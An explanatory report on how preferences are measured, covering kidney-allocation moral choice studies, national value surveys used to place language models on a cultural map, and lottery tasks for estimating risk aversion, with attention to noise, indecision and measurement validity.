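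The repeated pairs made up only a tenth of Study One and a fifth of Study Two. To use the rest, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session. One type of model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They had each model predict the choice in all 5.76 million possible pairs of Study Two patients, then counted how often two models' predictions matched.

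| Models compared in Study Two | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 73.4% |
| One perfectly consistent rule, different sessions | 88.6% |

The consistent rule was a computer program that gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, breaking ties by the number of dependents and then by the remaining features in a fixed order. At face value, a model fitted to a person's choices one day predicts their choices the next day only slightly better than a model fitted to a stranger's choices.

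The comparison exaggerates the problem. Each model in the first row learned from about 60 answers, compared with up to 600 in the second. Models with less data are less accurate, which lowers the agreement between one person's sessions. If the researchers had also used single sessions to compare different people, the second figure would probably have been below 73.4%.

The researchers treat the gap between 79.6 and 88.6% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. Clara's weights are fixed, but she would probably fall short of 88.6% too because her choices are partly random. The program's rule was also easy to learn, since waiting time alone decides about three quarters of random pairs, but its models still disagreed on 11.4% of pairs, more than half the rate for real people. Much of the disagreement between a person's sessions may therefore come from having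 too few answers.

A firmer lesson for developers is to train a personal model on several sessions and test it on a later one. The follow-up study suggests that such models would serve some users much worse than others. One type of personal model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and session models were both unstable than for people who were stable on both. Personal models still made fewer errors than a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's pooled answers.

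### Noise, changes of mind or preferences still forming

If the reversals are random noise, collecting more answers helps. Someone who picks A 86% of the time has about a 98% chance of picking A in at least three of five answers. Clara, who picks A 55% of the time, has only a 59% chance. More answers would measure her slight preference more precisely, but they would not make it stronger. A system that always gave the kidney to A on her behalf would turn that slight preference into a fixed rule.

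If people are changing their minds, averaging their answers can do harm, because it mixes current views with abandoned ones. Their answers should then grow less alike over time. Keswani and colleagues found this in the follow-up, which had three to five sessions per person, about two days apart. Agreement between the models fitted to a person's different sessions fell as the gap between sessions grew, but only weakly (correlation −0.12). Among the least stable people, the errors of personal models also increased with time from the training session in three of four tests. Noise alone would not produce either trend, so some people's preferences probably shifted, though not by much in two weeks.

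The researchers also report that this group's feature weights moved steadily further over the sessions. This is weaker evidence because they used a running total of the changes, which can't go down and would also rise with random variation.

People may also lack a settled preference and work one out only when asked. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans as they talked through three pairs, two from Boerstler's controversial set. Four changed their opinion during the conversation. One had said that hours of work shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients. Someone who imagines the missing details differently each time can reverse an answer without changing their values.

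If preferences form with practice, they should become simpler or steadier. In the follow-up, nearly half the participants belonged to groups that came to rely on fewer features. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired after hundreds of similar questions. A developer should copy the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations and that surveys should also collect people's reasons.

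The weak effect of time is evidence against lasting changes of mind as the main cause. But it doesn't show whether people have a fixed preference and report it with noise or form a new preference each time, which could also happen with choices between lotteries. This matters for tuning because averaging a person's answers gets closer to their view only if they have a fixed preference. The most changeable people may also have left the follow-up early, since only 404 of its 1,410 participants gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

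### Reasons that a weighted sum leaves out

In the interviews, some participants also described deciding in ways that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent in its usual form. That form scores each patient by a weighted sum of features, so a second dependent adds as much as the first. One participant cared only whether a patient had any dependents, because losing a parent would be terrible whether there was one child or two. Others counted waiting time only once it approached five years, when they thought the danger became serious. Some ignored small differences or decided by a single feature.

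A model with the wrong form can be wrong about someone who is perfectly consistent. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) describes models that learn people's rules of thumb from their choices. On Boerstler's data, these models were at least as accurate as the standard alternatives and gave more insight into how people had decided. Better models could reduce prediction errors and some of the disagreement between sessions, but they can't explain why a person gives different answers to an identical pair.

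Some moral concerns don't apply to a single pair of patients. If someone mainly wants kidneys to be shared fairly between rich and poor districts, whether the next one should go to a poor patient depends on who received the others, which the question doesn't mention. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) proves that isolated comparisons can't reveal the weight of certain priorities of this kind, however many answers a researcher collects. In one example, a person cares almost entirely about equality and very slightly about family, but the learning method fails to detect the concern for equality and recommends always favouring the family.

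### When people may decline to choose

The surveys by Boerstler and colleagues made participants choose, as the Moral Machine did, which hides indecision. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues had already tested for indecision in *Indecision Modeling* (2020). They gave two groups 15 kidney-allocation questions and let one group "flip a coin" instead of choosing. That group used the coin for 275 of its 930 answers (30%).

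In the group that had to choose a patient, 83% of answers favoured the more popular one. In the group that could flip a coin instead, the figure was 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for either patient, and 89% if flips are left out. If the groups were otherwise alike, people who would prefer to flip a coin seem to favour the more popular patient by roughly 70 to 30 when they have to choose. Forcing a choice can therefore make small differences look decisive. When one patient had three drinks a week, the other had four, and they were otherwise identical, people overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker if they had to choose, but most preferred the coin if they could use it.

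Indecision also appears to be common when people explain themselves. Flanigan and Si reexamined the 20 interviews and found signs of it in 18. Eight people showed signs on at least two of the three pairs. The signs they counted included hedging and self-correction, which are frequent in ordinary speech, so the count is probably too high.

They then used simulations to estimate how much benefit is lost by forcing a choice. When simulated people resolved their indecision by favouring the patient most like themselves, the learned rule lost 2.6% of the available benefit on average and 39% in the worst case, judged by the person's own priorities. Allowing people to report indecision also sped up learning in most conditions. In one condition, the method that allowed indecision estimated the weights accurately after about 25 questions, while an idealised forced-choice method was still less accurate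 after 100. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, but real people might use the option to avoid thinking.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now several generations old. The models agreed with people on Boerstler's easy pairs but often preferred the patient fewer people chose on the controversial ones. Compared with people, they gave more weight to years of life gained and hours of work, and less to waiting time and obesity. When a simpler set of questions included the option of a coin flip, the models rarely chose it, and did so far less often than people.

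Training on human answers only partly corrected this. The researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, who could flip a coin instead of choosing. The best model's accuracy on new pairs rose from 45% to 66%, about the same as simple statistical methods. The trained models did flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were on pairs where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Each person saw each pair only once, so we can't tell how often they would have flipped again on the same pair, or how much of their indecision any model could have predicted.

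## National value surveys used to place models on a cultural map

National surveys cover much more of what people value than choices between kidney patients do, with questions on religion, family, politics and happiness. The World Values Survey has run in waves since the early 1980s, and the Integrated Values Survey combines its data with those of the European Values Study. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the questions to draw a map on which each surveyed country is a point. Researchers now place language models on this map to judge which cultures the models resemble.

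### Ten questions and two axes

The horizontal axis runs from survival values to self-expression values, and the vertical axis from traditional to secular-rational values. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), countries are higher on the map where religious doctrine plays a smaller role, and further right where people plan their lives more independently of their kin. Five questions mainly determine each axis.

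| Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular-rational |
|---|---|
| How happy are you? | How important is God in your life? |
| Can most people be trusted? | Is abortion justifiable? |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | How proud are you of your nationality? |
| Have you signed a petition, or might you? | Would more respect for authority be good? |
| Which national goals matter most, such as free speech or order? | Which qualities should children learn, such as independence or obedience? |

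To draw the map, researchers average each country's answers and put the ten averages on a common scale. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the ten that separates the countries most, and a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that best separates them on what remains. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, rescale these two components to match the published map:

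x = 1.81 × first component + 0.38

y = 1.61 × second component − 0.01

Each component averages zero across the countries, so the average country is at x = 0.38 and y = −0.01.

Researchers place a model on the map by asking it the same ten questions and applying the same weights to its answers. Some of the questions, such as how proud it is of its nationality, make little sense for a model, so the prompt usually gives it a role such as "an average human being". Nguyen and Ahmad build on Yan Tao and colleagues (2024), who placed five GPT models on a map of 107 countries and found that the models were close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

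Different survey answers can produce the same position on the map. For example, a population that trusts strangers but condemns homosexuality can have the same horizontal position as one that accepts homosexuality but trusts nobody.

### Schwartz's circle of values

The main alternative is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as pleasure and excitement, are easy to pursue together, while opposite ones, such as excitement and security, conflict. The 19 combine into four broader values: self-transcendence (concern for others), conservation, self-enhancement and openness to change.

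The current version of Schwartz's questionnaire has 57 items, three for each value. Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. One item given to language models in *AI Psychometrics* describes someone to whom "thinking up new ideas and being creative" is important.

Researchers often centre the scores by subtracting each person's average rating across all items. This removes the effect of a habit of rating everything highly, which the Moral Foundations Questionnaire can't separate from strong convictions. Centring also removes the effect of any real tendency to care more about everything, but that matters less here because the theory is about which values take priority when they conflict.

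### Whether countries can be compared

The World Values Survey reports that countries' positions relative to each other have been very stable since the 1980s. This is good evidence of reliability, but a mistranslated question or a national habit of answering in a certain way would also keep positions stable if it repeated in every wave.

Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found little evidence that people's answers reflect a consistent orientation on either axis. They also tested two newer indices by Welzel, which did better but still seemed comparable only among a few rich democracies. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, notes that their test of invariance covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them represented by only one country each.

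Sokolov extended the test to all ten zones, using one of the newer indices, a 12-item successor to the self-expression axis. The index failed even configural invariance, because every zone had at least one item with a weak or negative loading. Only the three items on homosexuality, abortion and divorce were comparable across countries. That doesn't make the map's axes comparable, since homosexuality belongs to the horizontal axis and abortion to the vertical one.

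Welzel and Inglehart replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They accept that the items may not correlate among individuals, but argue that the index describes societies. In their view, it works like a decathlon score, which is meaningful even if good sprinters are often poor at the shot put. They would judge the index by how well it predicts facts outside the survey. They report that their indices explain 60 to 80 per cent of the differences between about 100 countries in areas such as economic development and institutional performance.

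Rudnev (2016) objects in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that a variable can predict many things without measuring what it is named for. Sokolov adds that errors shared by a whole country, such as a habit of choosing extreme answers, don't cancel out in the national average.

Such errors can also inflate correlations between countries. Sokolov tested this with the three comparable items, which correlated at −0.50 with willingness to fight for one's country. Correcting for measurement error weakened the correlation only to −0.44, so the relationship was mostly real, though the other items could have larger errors. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that the problem is overstated. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues respond in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of their key arguments are statistically incorrect.

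Even if Welzel and Inglehart are right about countries, their defence doesn't extend to models, because a model has no economy or parliament for its position to predict. To establish predictive validity for models, researchers would need to show that those in different parts of the map behave differently in use.

Schwartz's questionnaire has better evidence of comparability, but not enough to justify comparing averages across cultural groups. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) analysed answers from 53,472 people to 32 language versions of the questionnaire. The four broader values had internal consistency (alpha) above 0.70 in every group. Of the 19 narrower values, humility had the lowest average alpha, at 0.47.

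Three of the four broader values reached metric invariance (equal loadings), and self-enhancement came close after adjustments. None reached scalar invariance (equal intercepts). For self-transcendence, CFI fell from 0.953 with the same grouping of items to 0.947 with equal loadings, and then to 0.877 with equal intercepts. The second drop was seven times the permitted 0.01. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore write that publishing national norms would be misleading. Researchers can still compare how people in different countries rank the values. Most groups ranked kindness to people close to them near the top and power near the bottom.

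This limits what can be learned from comparing models with people. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* compared four early chatbots with the data from these 49 groups. A difference in the order of a chatbot's values would be easier to interpret than a difference in their levels, but even interpreting the order assumes that the items work in chatbots as they do in people.

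### A noise-to-signal ratio for models

Nguyen and Ahmad tested whether models' answers to the map's ten questions are stable enough to interpret. They used 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, several small Chinese models and AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic text. They based the map on the 88 countries with complete data. For each model and question they calculated

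noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across random seeds + spread across prompts) / spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. The spread across seeds comes from asking the same question ten times with the same prompt. The spread across prompts comes from 30 versions of the instruction, which combine ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. The spread between models is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in a model's answer is larger than the typical difference between models.

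Gemma 2 2B's answers to the question about the importance of God, which has a ten-point scale, had a spread of 1.62 across seeds and 1.52 across prompts. The spread between models was 1.90, so Gemma's ratio was (1.62 + 1.52)/1.90, or 1.65. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer with every seed and had a spread of 0.37 across prompts, for a ratio of 0.19.

The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that had enough valid answers. Seven of the 12 models had a median ratio below 1, so one could distinguish their answers from noise on at least half the questions. Only Qwen2.5-3B had a ratio below 1 on all ten questions. The table shows six of the models.

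| Model | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Median ratio | Questions above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

Claude's ratio is a lower limit because Anthropic doesn't let users vary the seed, so its spread across seeds counted as zero.

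Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that adding the two kinds of noise is a strict choice. If the two are independent, the usual method is to add their squares and take the square root. This lowers Gemma's ratio from 1.65 to 1.17 and leaves roughly 36 of the 117 pairs above 1. The ratio also applies to a single answer, and averaging over ten seeds would cut Gemma's seed noise from 1.62 to about 0.5. Averaging over tones would reduce noise too, but it wouldn't show which tone to use.

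The "signal" is the spread between the models in the study, not between countries, so a model's noise-to-signal ratio depends on which other models the researchers include. Claude changed its answer about homosexuality under 25 of 29 alternative prompts, but its ratio was only 0.57 because the models disagreed so much on that question. If the other models had agreed more, the same answers from Claude would have counted as mostly noise.

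Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by no more than 0.11, but it is off the top of the chart on which Nguyen and Ahmad plotted the countries, so its highly repeatable position doesn't show a resemblance to any culture.

Two models couldn't be placed on the map because they refused some questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT refused the question about pride in its nationality. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can create other problems. The researchers had earlier asked about "the role of God", and the median ratio for that question fell from 1.45 to 0.95 when they restored the survey's wording.

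### Stability, extrapolation and steering

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test three assumptions behind such research. One of their two question sets combines questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research. They didn't place models on the map, so their results bear on the general method.

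To test stability, the researchers gave the models 180 survey questions and reversed the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. Answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also had models rate cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, individualist or collectivist. Ratings changed significantly on at least three of six cultural dimensions when the researchers changed the number of points on the scale, the role given to the model, whether it compared letters or rated them separately, or whether it had to give reasons. Some of these changes could reasonably affect a judgement, since a job applicant and a hiring manager may want different things from a letter. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have been more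 consistent.

Extrapolation means inferring that a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others. The researchers had models answer a 24-question survey as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions of the survey. Groups based on only one or two dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance. The same was true of real national data, so the problem is summarising any culture by a few scores. Agreement rose above 0.8 with more dimensions, partly because each larger subset contained most of the data used for the full grouping.

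The researchers tested steering by asking models to answer the 180 questions as a typical person from each of 15 countries. The average distance between models' and people's answers was 6.14 times the distance between the countries themselves. Optimising the prompt on half the questions reduced the ratio to 1.94. The human data apparently consist of one averaged set of answers per country, so the comparison penalises a model that answers like an individual citizen. If half the people in each of two countries answer 0.33 and the other half answer 0.67, both averages are 0.5 and the distance between the countries is zero, but a model that imitated any one citizen perfectly would be 0.17 away from both.

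*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) is more favourable to steering. It reports that models, when asked to answer for a particular country at the time of a particular survey, represent differences between countries accurately but changes over time unreliably. Models may be partly recalling the published map, which would help them place a country such as Sweden more than track how far it has moved. Success with one survey may not carry over to another, and results for the MFQ-2 under national prompts were mixed.

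The answer format can matter even more than the prompt. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) fitted utilities to models' forced choices and reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above those in others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, using pairs drawn from 11 countries. It favoured some countries when the four-point scale had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

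As with the Moral Machine, the forced choice hid the answer the respondent would otherwise give. The preferences may still be meaningful. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, so a habit of picking the first option can't explain why some countries did better. GPT-4o may have a slight leaning that it follows only when it can't stay neutral. An auditor would need to know whether the model can decline to rank people once it is deployed.

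### The lean towards self-expression

One finding holds despite these problems. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were in the self-expression half of the map, and all scored higher on self-expression than the average country, although the prompt told them to answer as an ordinary person. The models' average position was only 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues reported for GPT models. This supports the repeated finding that models as a group lean towards Western, English-speaking countries.

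The finding is weaker for individual models. They ranged from −1.72 to 3.96 on the vertical axis, so their average position is close to that of Western countries partly because high and low values cancel out. The evidence doesn't show that a particular model resembles one Western country more than another.

The cause of the lean is also uncertain. Tao and colleagues attributed it to the training data, but three Chinese Qwen models also leaned towards self-expression. A tendency to give respectable answers could also produce the lean, because trusting others, being happy and accepting homosexuality all move a model towards self-expression. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B gave homosexuality the maximum score of 10 whenever they answered. Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, so the Qwen models might have answered differently in Chinese.

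## Lottery choices as a measure of risk aversion

Surveys of values depend on how people describe themselves. To measure attitudes to risk, economists more often have people choose between lotteries, which are options with known payoffs and probabilities. They then pay out one of the choices, so a careless answer can cost the respondent money.

### Expected value and utility

A lottery's expected value is its average payoff over many repetitions. A lottery with an equal chance of paying $20 or $100 has an expected value of $60. A risk-neutral person values this lottery as much as a sure $60. A risk-averse person prefers the sure $60 and would accept somewhat less to avoid the gamble.

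Expected utility theory explains this by assuming that people average the utility of the payoffs, meaning how much each payoff is worth to them, instead of the dollar amounts. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, a graph of utility against money gets flatter as it rises. A drop from $60 to $20 then reduces utility more than a rise from $60 to $100 increases it. The more the graph curves, the more risk-averse the person is.

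A common formula for the curve is

utility of x dollars = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. It is zero for a risk-neutral person, positive for a risk-averse one and negative for someone who seeks risk. (At r = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the logarithm of x.) When r is 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of the payoff. The square roots of 20 and 100 average 7.24, which is the square root of about 52, so this person would be equally happy with a sure $52. Economists call that amount the lottery's certainty equivalent.

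### Ten choices between two lotteries

In a multiple price list, respondents choose between two options in each row of a table, and one option becomes more attractive from row to row. *Context matters* calls the list from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002) possibly the most popular method. In this list, Option A, the safer one, pays $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is the same for both options and rises by ten percentage points per row.

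| Row | Chance of higher payoff | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | r if this is the last safe choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | below −0.95 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | −0.95 to −0.49 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.49 to −0.15 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
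| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 to 1.37 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | above 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | – |

A risk-neutral person chooses the option with the higher expected value. A's expected value is 16 cents higher than B's in row four and 18 cents lower in row five, so this person chooses A in the first four rows and switches to B in row five.

Someone with an r of 0.5 switches later. In row six, the average square root of the payoffs is 1.35 for A and 1.30 for B, so this person still chooses A. In row seven, the averages are 1.37 and 1.47, so they switch to B after six safe choices. Other values of r also lead to six safe choices, so this result only places r between 0.41, where a person would be indifferent in row six, and 0.68, where they would be indifferent in row seven.

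*How to reveal people's preferences* notes that this conversion assumes people follow expected utility theory and have the same r at all stakes. Holt and Laury's results contradict the second assumption. With a constant r, multiplying every payoff by 20 would leave all choices unchanged. When participants played for these larger sums in cash, the share who made more than four safe choices rose from 66% to 81%. When the larger sums were hypothetical, their choices didn't change significantly. Practice is unlikely to explain the rise, because the hypothetical round also came after the small-stakes one. A coefficient measured with a few dollars may therefore understate how cautious someone is with their savings, and questions about imaginary savings may not reveal this caution either.

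### What one mistaken row does

Suppose someone with an r of 0.5 misreads row seven and chooses A. Holt and Laury score the total number of safe choices, so the score rises to seven and the estimate of r rises to between 0.68 and 0.97. If the person instead chooses B by mistake in either row six or row one, the estimate falls to between 0.15 and 0.41.

Six safe choices imply a certainty equivalent of $50 to $54 for the lottery between $20 and $100. The first mistake would change this range to $45 to $50, and the second would change it to $54 to $58.

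Some mistakes are easy to see. In the first round, 28 of Holt and Laury's 212 participants switched to B and later went back to A. *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk* reports that 16 of 100 people chose a sure €2 over a sure €3.85 in the last row. But a single mistake next to the switching point produces the same choices as a slightly different attitude to risk.

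*How Serious is the Measurement-Error Problem in a Popular Risk-Aversion Task?* (2019) estimated measurement error from people who had completed Holt and Laury's list twice. Error accounted for about half the variance in scores, for a reliability of about 0.5. Estimates from 16 datasets give a similar share for other lottery tasks. The number of safe choices in Holt and Laury's small-stakes rounds had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so one person's score has a standard error of about one safe choice. Someone whose true score is six would usually score between four and eight, which ranges from risk neutrality to an r of 1.37.

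### Random answers that look like an attitude

Errors on a price list don't necessarily cancel out. Someone who flips a coin in every row of the Holt-Laury list makes five safe choices on average, one more than a risk-neutral person, and has a 62% chance of scoring as risk-averse. The risky option, B, has the higher expected value in six rows and the safe option, A, in only four, so a risk-neutral person has more chances to choose A by mistake than B.

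Random answers can make people look more or less risk-averse than they are, depending on the list's design. On a ten-row list where the riskier option has the higher expected value in seven rows, a risk-neutral person who answers at random in 40% of rows makes 3.8 safe choices on average instead of three, and looks risk-averse. If the riskier option has the higher expected value in only three rows, the same person makes 6.2 safe choices on average instead of seven, and looks risk-seeking.

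Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, used this effect to test the common finding that people who score higher on cognitive tests are less risk-averse. They gave lists with different biases to a sample of the general Danish population. By changing the list, they could make the correlation between ability and risk aversion negative or positive. A working-paper version also reports that no significant relationship remained once the statistical model allowed some people to answer more randomly than others.

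*Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) combined 62 correlations from 30 studies with 18,422 participants. The average correlation between cognitive ability and risk aversion was −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. It was −0.10 for tasks on which random answers look risk-averse and 0.02 for balanced tasks, as one would expect if less able people make more errors but are no more risk-averse. But in that case the correlation should also have been clearly positive for tasks on which random answers look risk-seeking, and it averaged only 0.01. The Danish experiment is stronger evidence because it varied the lists within one population.

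Noisy answers are related to more than cognitive ability. *Robust inference in risk elicitation tasks* (2020) reports that age and education are strongly related to noise too. A bank that gave its clients a typical price list could therefore mistake differences in how well they understood the list for differences in how much risk they wanted. A researcher could make the same mistake with a language model that chooses between lotteries without regard to the odds.

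### The same people on six tasks

If lottery tasks measure a single disposition, a person's results should agree from one task to the next. Andreas Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested this with 1,507 people aged 20 to 36, who spent a day in a laboratory in Basel or Berlin and completed six tasks for money. The table shows, for each task, how many people took more risk than a risk-neutral person would and how closely people's rank matched their rank on the Holt-Laury list.

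| Task | What people do | Risk-seeking | Correlation with Holt-Laury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | Earn a little for each pump, but lose it all if the balloon bursts | 0% | 0.08 |
| Price lists | Choose between 56 pairs of lotteries, most with possible losses | 16% | 0.34 |
| Adaptive lotteries | Choose between pairs that a computer adjusts to earlier choices | 23% | 0.21 |
| Holt-Laury | Choose between two lotteries in ten rows | 24% | – |
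| Marbles | Choose between an even gamble and one shown as a grid of marbles | 32% | 0.15 |
| Cards | Turn over cards for gains until they stop or hit a loss card | 79% | 0.06 |

Whether a person came out as risk-averse often depended on the task. Only 13% of participants fell on the same side of risk neutrality in all six tasks, compared with the 9% expected if each person's results were unrelated.

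People's rankings were also only weakly consistent across tasks. Consistent rankings would have been enough to identify a bank's more cautious clients, but correlations between tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, so someone's rank on the Holt-Laury list gave almost no information about their rank in the card game.

Pedroni and colleagues then considered whether expected utility theory was too simple to reveal a consistent preference. They fitted choices in three of the tasks with cumulative prospect theory, which allows people to weigh losses differently from gains and to give some probabilities too much or too little weight. A loss-aversion parameter above 1 means that losses count for more than equal gains. The typical values were 1.36 and 1.64 in the two lottery tasks, but 0.43 in the card game, where people seemed to care less about losses than gains. Individuals' parameters were barely correlated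 across tasks. Only 17% of participants were best described by the same model of choice in all three tasks.

Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct their risk preferences when they are tested, using a strategy that depends on the format of the task. If so, more testing would not produce one number that describes a client in every setting, and a developer would have to measure preferences in a setting close to the one where the agent will act. But they consider it too early to conclude that people have no consistent risk preference. All the correlations were positive, and questionnaires about risk-taking agree with each other much better than these tasks do.

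Some of the disagreement comes from the rules of the tasks. In the balloon task, a risk-neutral person would aim for 64 pumps, but half of the 30 balloons burst before that point, so counting pumps can make people look more cautious than they meant to be. *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2016) simulated such effects for four tasks and found that they explained part of the variation in estimates, but real participants' results varied more than the simulations could account for. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (Holzmeister and Stefan, 2020) also found considerable differences when the same people did four common tasks.

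### Correcting for error with a second measurement

Random error could produce many of these low correlations. If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.5, the attenuation formula implies that the observed correlation is half the true one. Correcting for this would raise the correlation between the Holt-Laury list and the other price lists from 0.34 to 0.68, which is strong, but would raise its correlation with the card game only from 0.06 to 0.12.

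Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, propose measuring each disposition twice so that researchers can correct for the error. If the errors on the two occasions are independent, the correlation between duplicates estimates reliability, and researchers can run the attenuation formula backwards:

corrected correlation = observed correlation between tasks / √(correlation between duplicates of the first task × correlation between duplicates of the second)

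For example, if the duplicates of each task correlate at 0.5 and the two tasks correlate at 0.25, the corrected correlation is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. The full method, obviously related instrumental variables, uses each duplicate to correct the error in the other and then combines the results. When the economists applied it to four risk measures from 819 students at the California Institute of Technology, the correlations rose substantially.

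Research on pension fund members also supports the noise explanation. Simulated members who chose at random half the time were about as inconsistent across methods as the real members.

Pedroni and colleagues also tried to correct for measurement error, and report that their overall results hardly changed. Part of the difference may come from their choice of tasks, which varied widely in format. They expected more similar tasks to agree better. Noise can plausibly explain much of the disagreement between price lists, but it is a less convincing explanation for why most people avoid risk with lotteries and seek it with cards.

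The correction removes only errors that differ between the duplicates. Some people, for instance, may switch near the middle of any list because that seems reasonable. Suppose two lists measure unrelated dispositions. On each list, the disposition contributes 1 unit of variance, the habit of switching in the middle contributes 1, and random error contributes 2. Duplicates of each list correlate at 0.5 because the disposition and the habit both repeat. The two lists correlate at 0.25 because they share the habit, and the correction doubles this to 0.5, even though the true correlation between the dispositions is zero.

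Even without a shared habit, estimates of how much a disposition affects some outcome can be wrong. *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025) examines predictors that researchers have to infer from noisy indicators, which is common in political science. It shows that corrections based on instrumental variables can be biased in this situation, sometimes by more than an analysis that ignores the error. It proposes an alternative that splits the indicators into separate sets and uses the correlation between them.

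The method's main limitation for matching an agent to a user is that it corrects the estimated relationship between variables across a sample but leaves each person's score as noisy as before. A developer might learn that risk aversion in lotteries correlates at 0.6 with caution in investing, after correction for measurement error, and still not know whether a client who made seven safe choices misread a row.

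### Prudence and temperance

Even a perfectly measured r may describe too little of a person's attitude to risk. In expected utility theory, risk aversion concerns how much the utility curve bends. People's choices also depend on how that bend changes as they get richer, which economists describe with two further dispositions, prudence and temperance.

Prudence is a preference for facing an unavoidable risk when one is better off. Suppose a coin flip decides whether you get €100 or €50, and you have to attach a second bet, an equal chance of winning or losing €20, to one of the two results. A prudent person attaches it to the €100. Both choices have the same average outcome, €75, and the same variance, but the worst outcome is €50 if the bet is attached to the €100 and €30 if it is attached to the €50.

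Temperance is a preference for spreading out independent risks. Imagine two such €20 bets and another coin flip. You can face one bet whichever way the coin lands, or both if it lands heads and neither if it lands tails. A temperate person chooses the first arrangement, which has the same average and variance as the second but cannot cost you €40.

The standard formula can't represent these dispositions separately. Risk aversion corresponds to a negative second derivative of the utility function, prudence to a positive third derivative, and temperance to a negative fourth. In the power formula used above, r determines all three. On the usual scales, a risk aversion of 0.5 implies a prudence of 1.5 and a temperance of 2.5. Two people who made the same six safe choices would therefore get identical values, even if only one of them strongly preferred to avoid a small chance of a very bad outcome.

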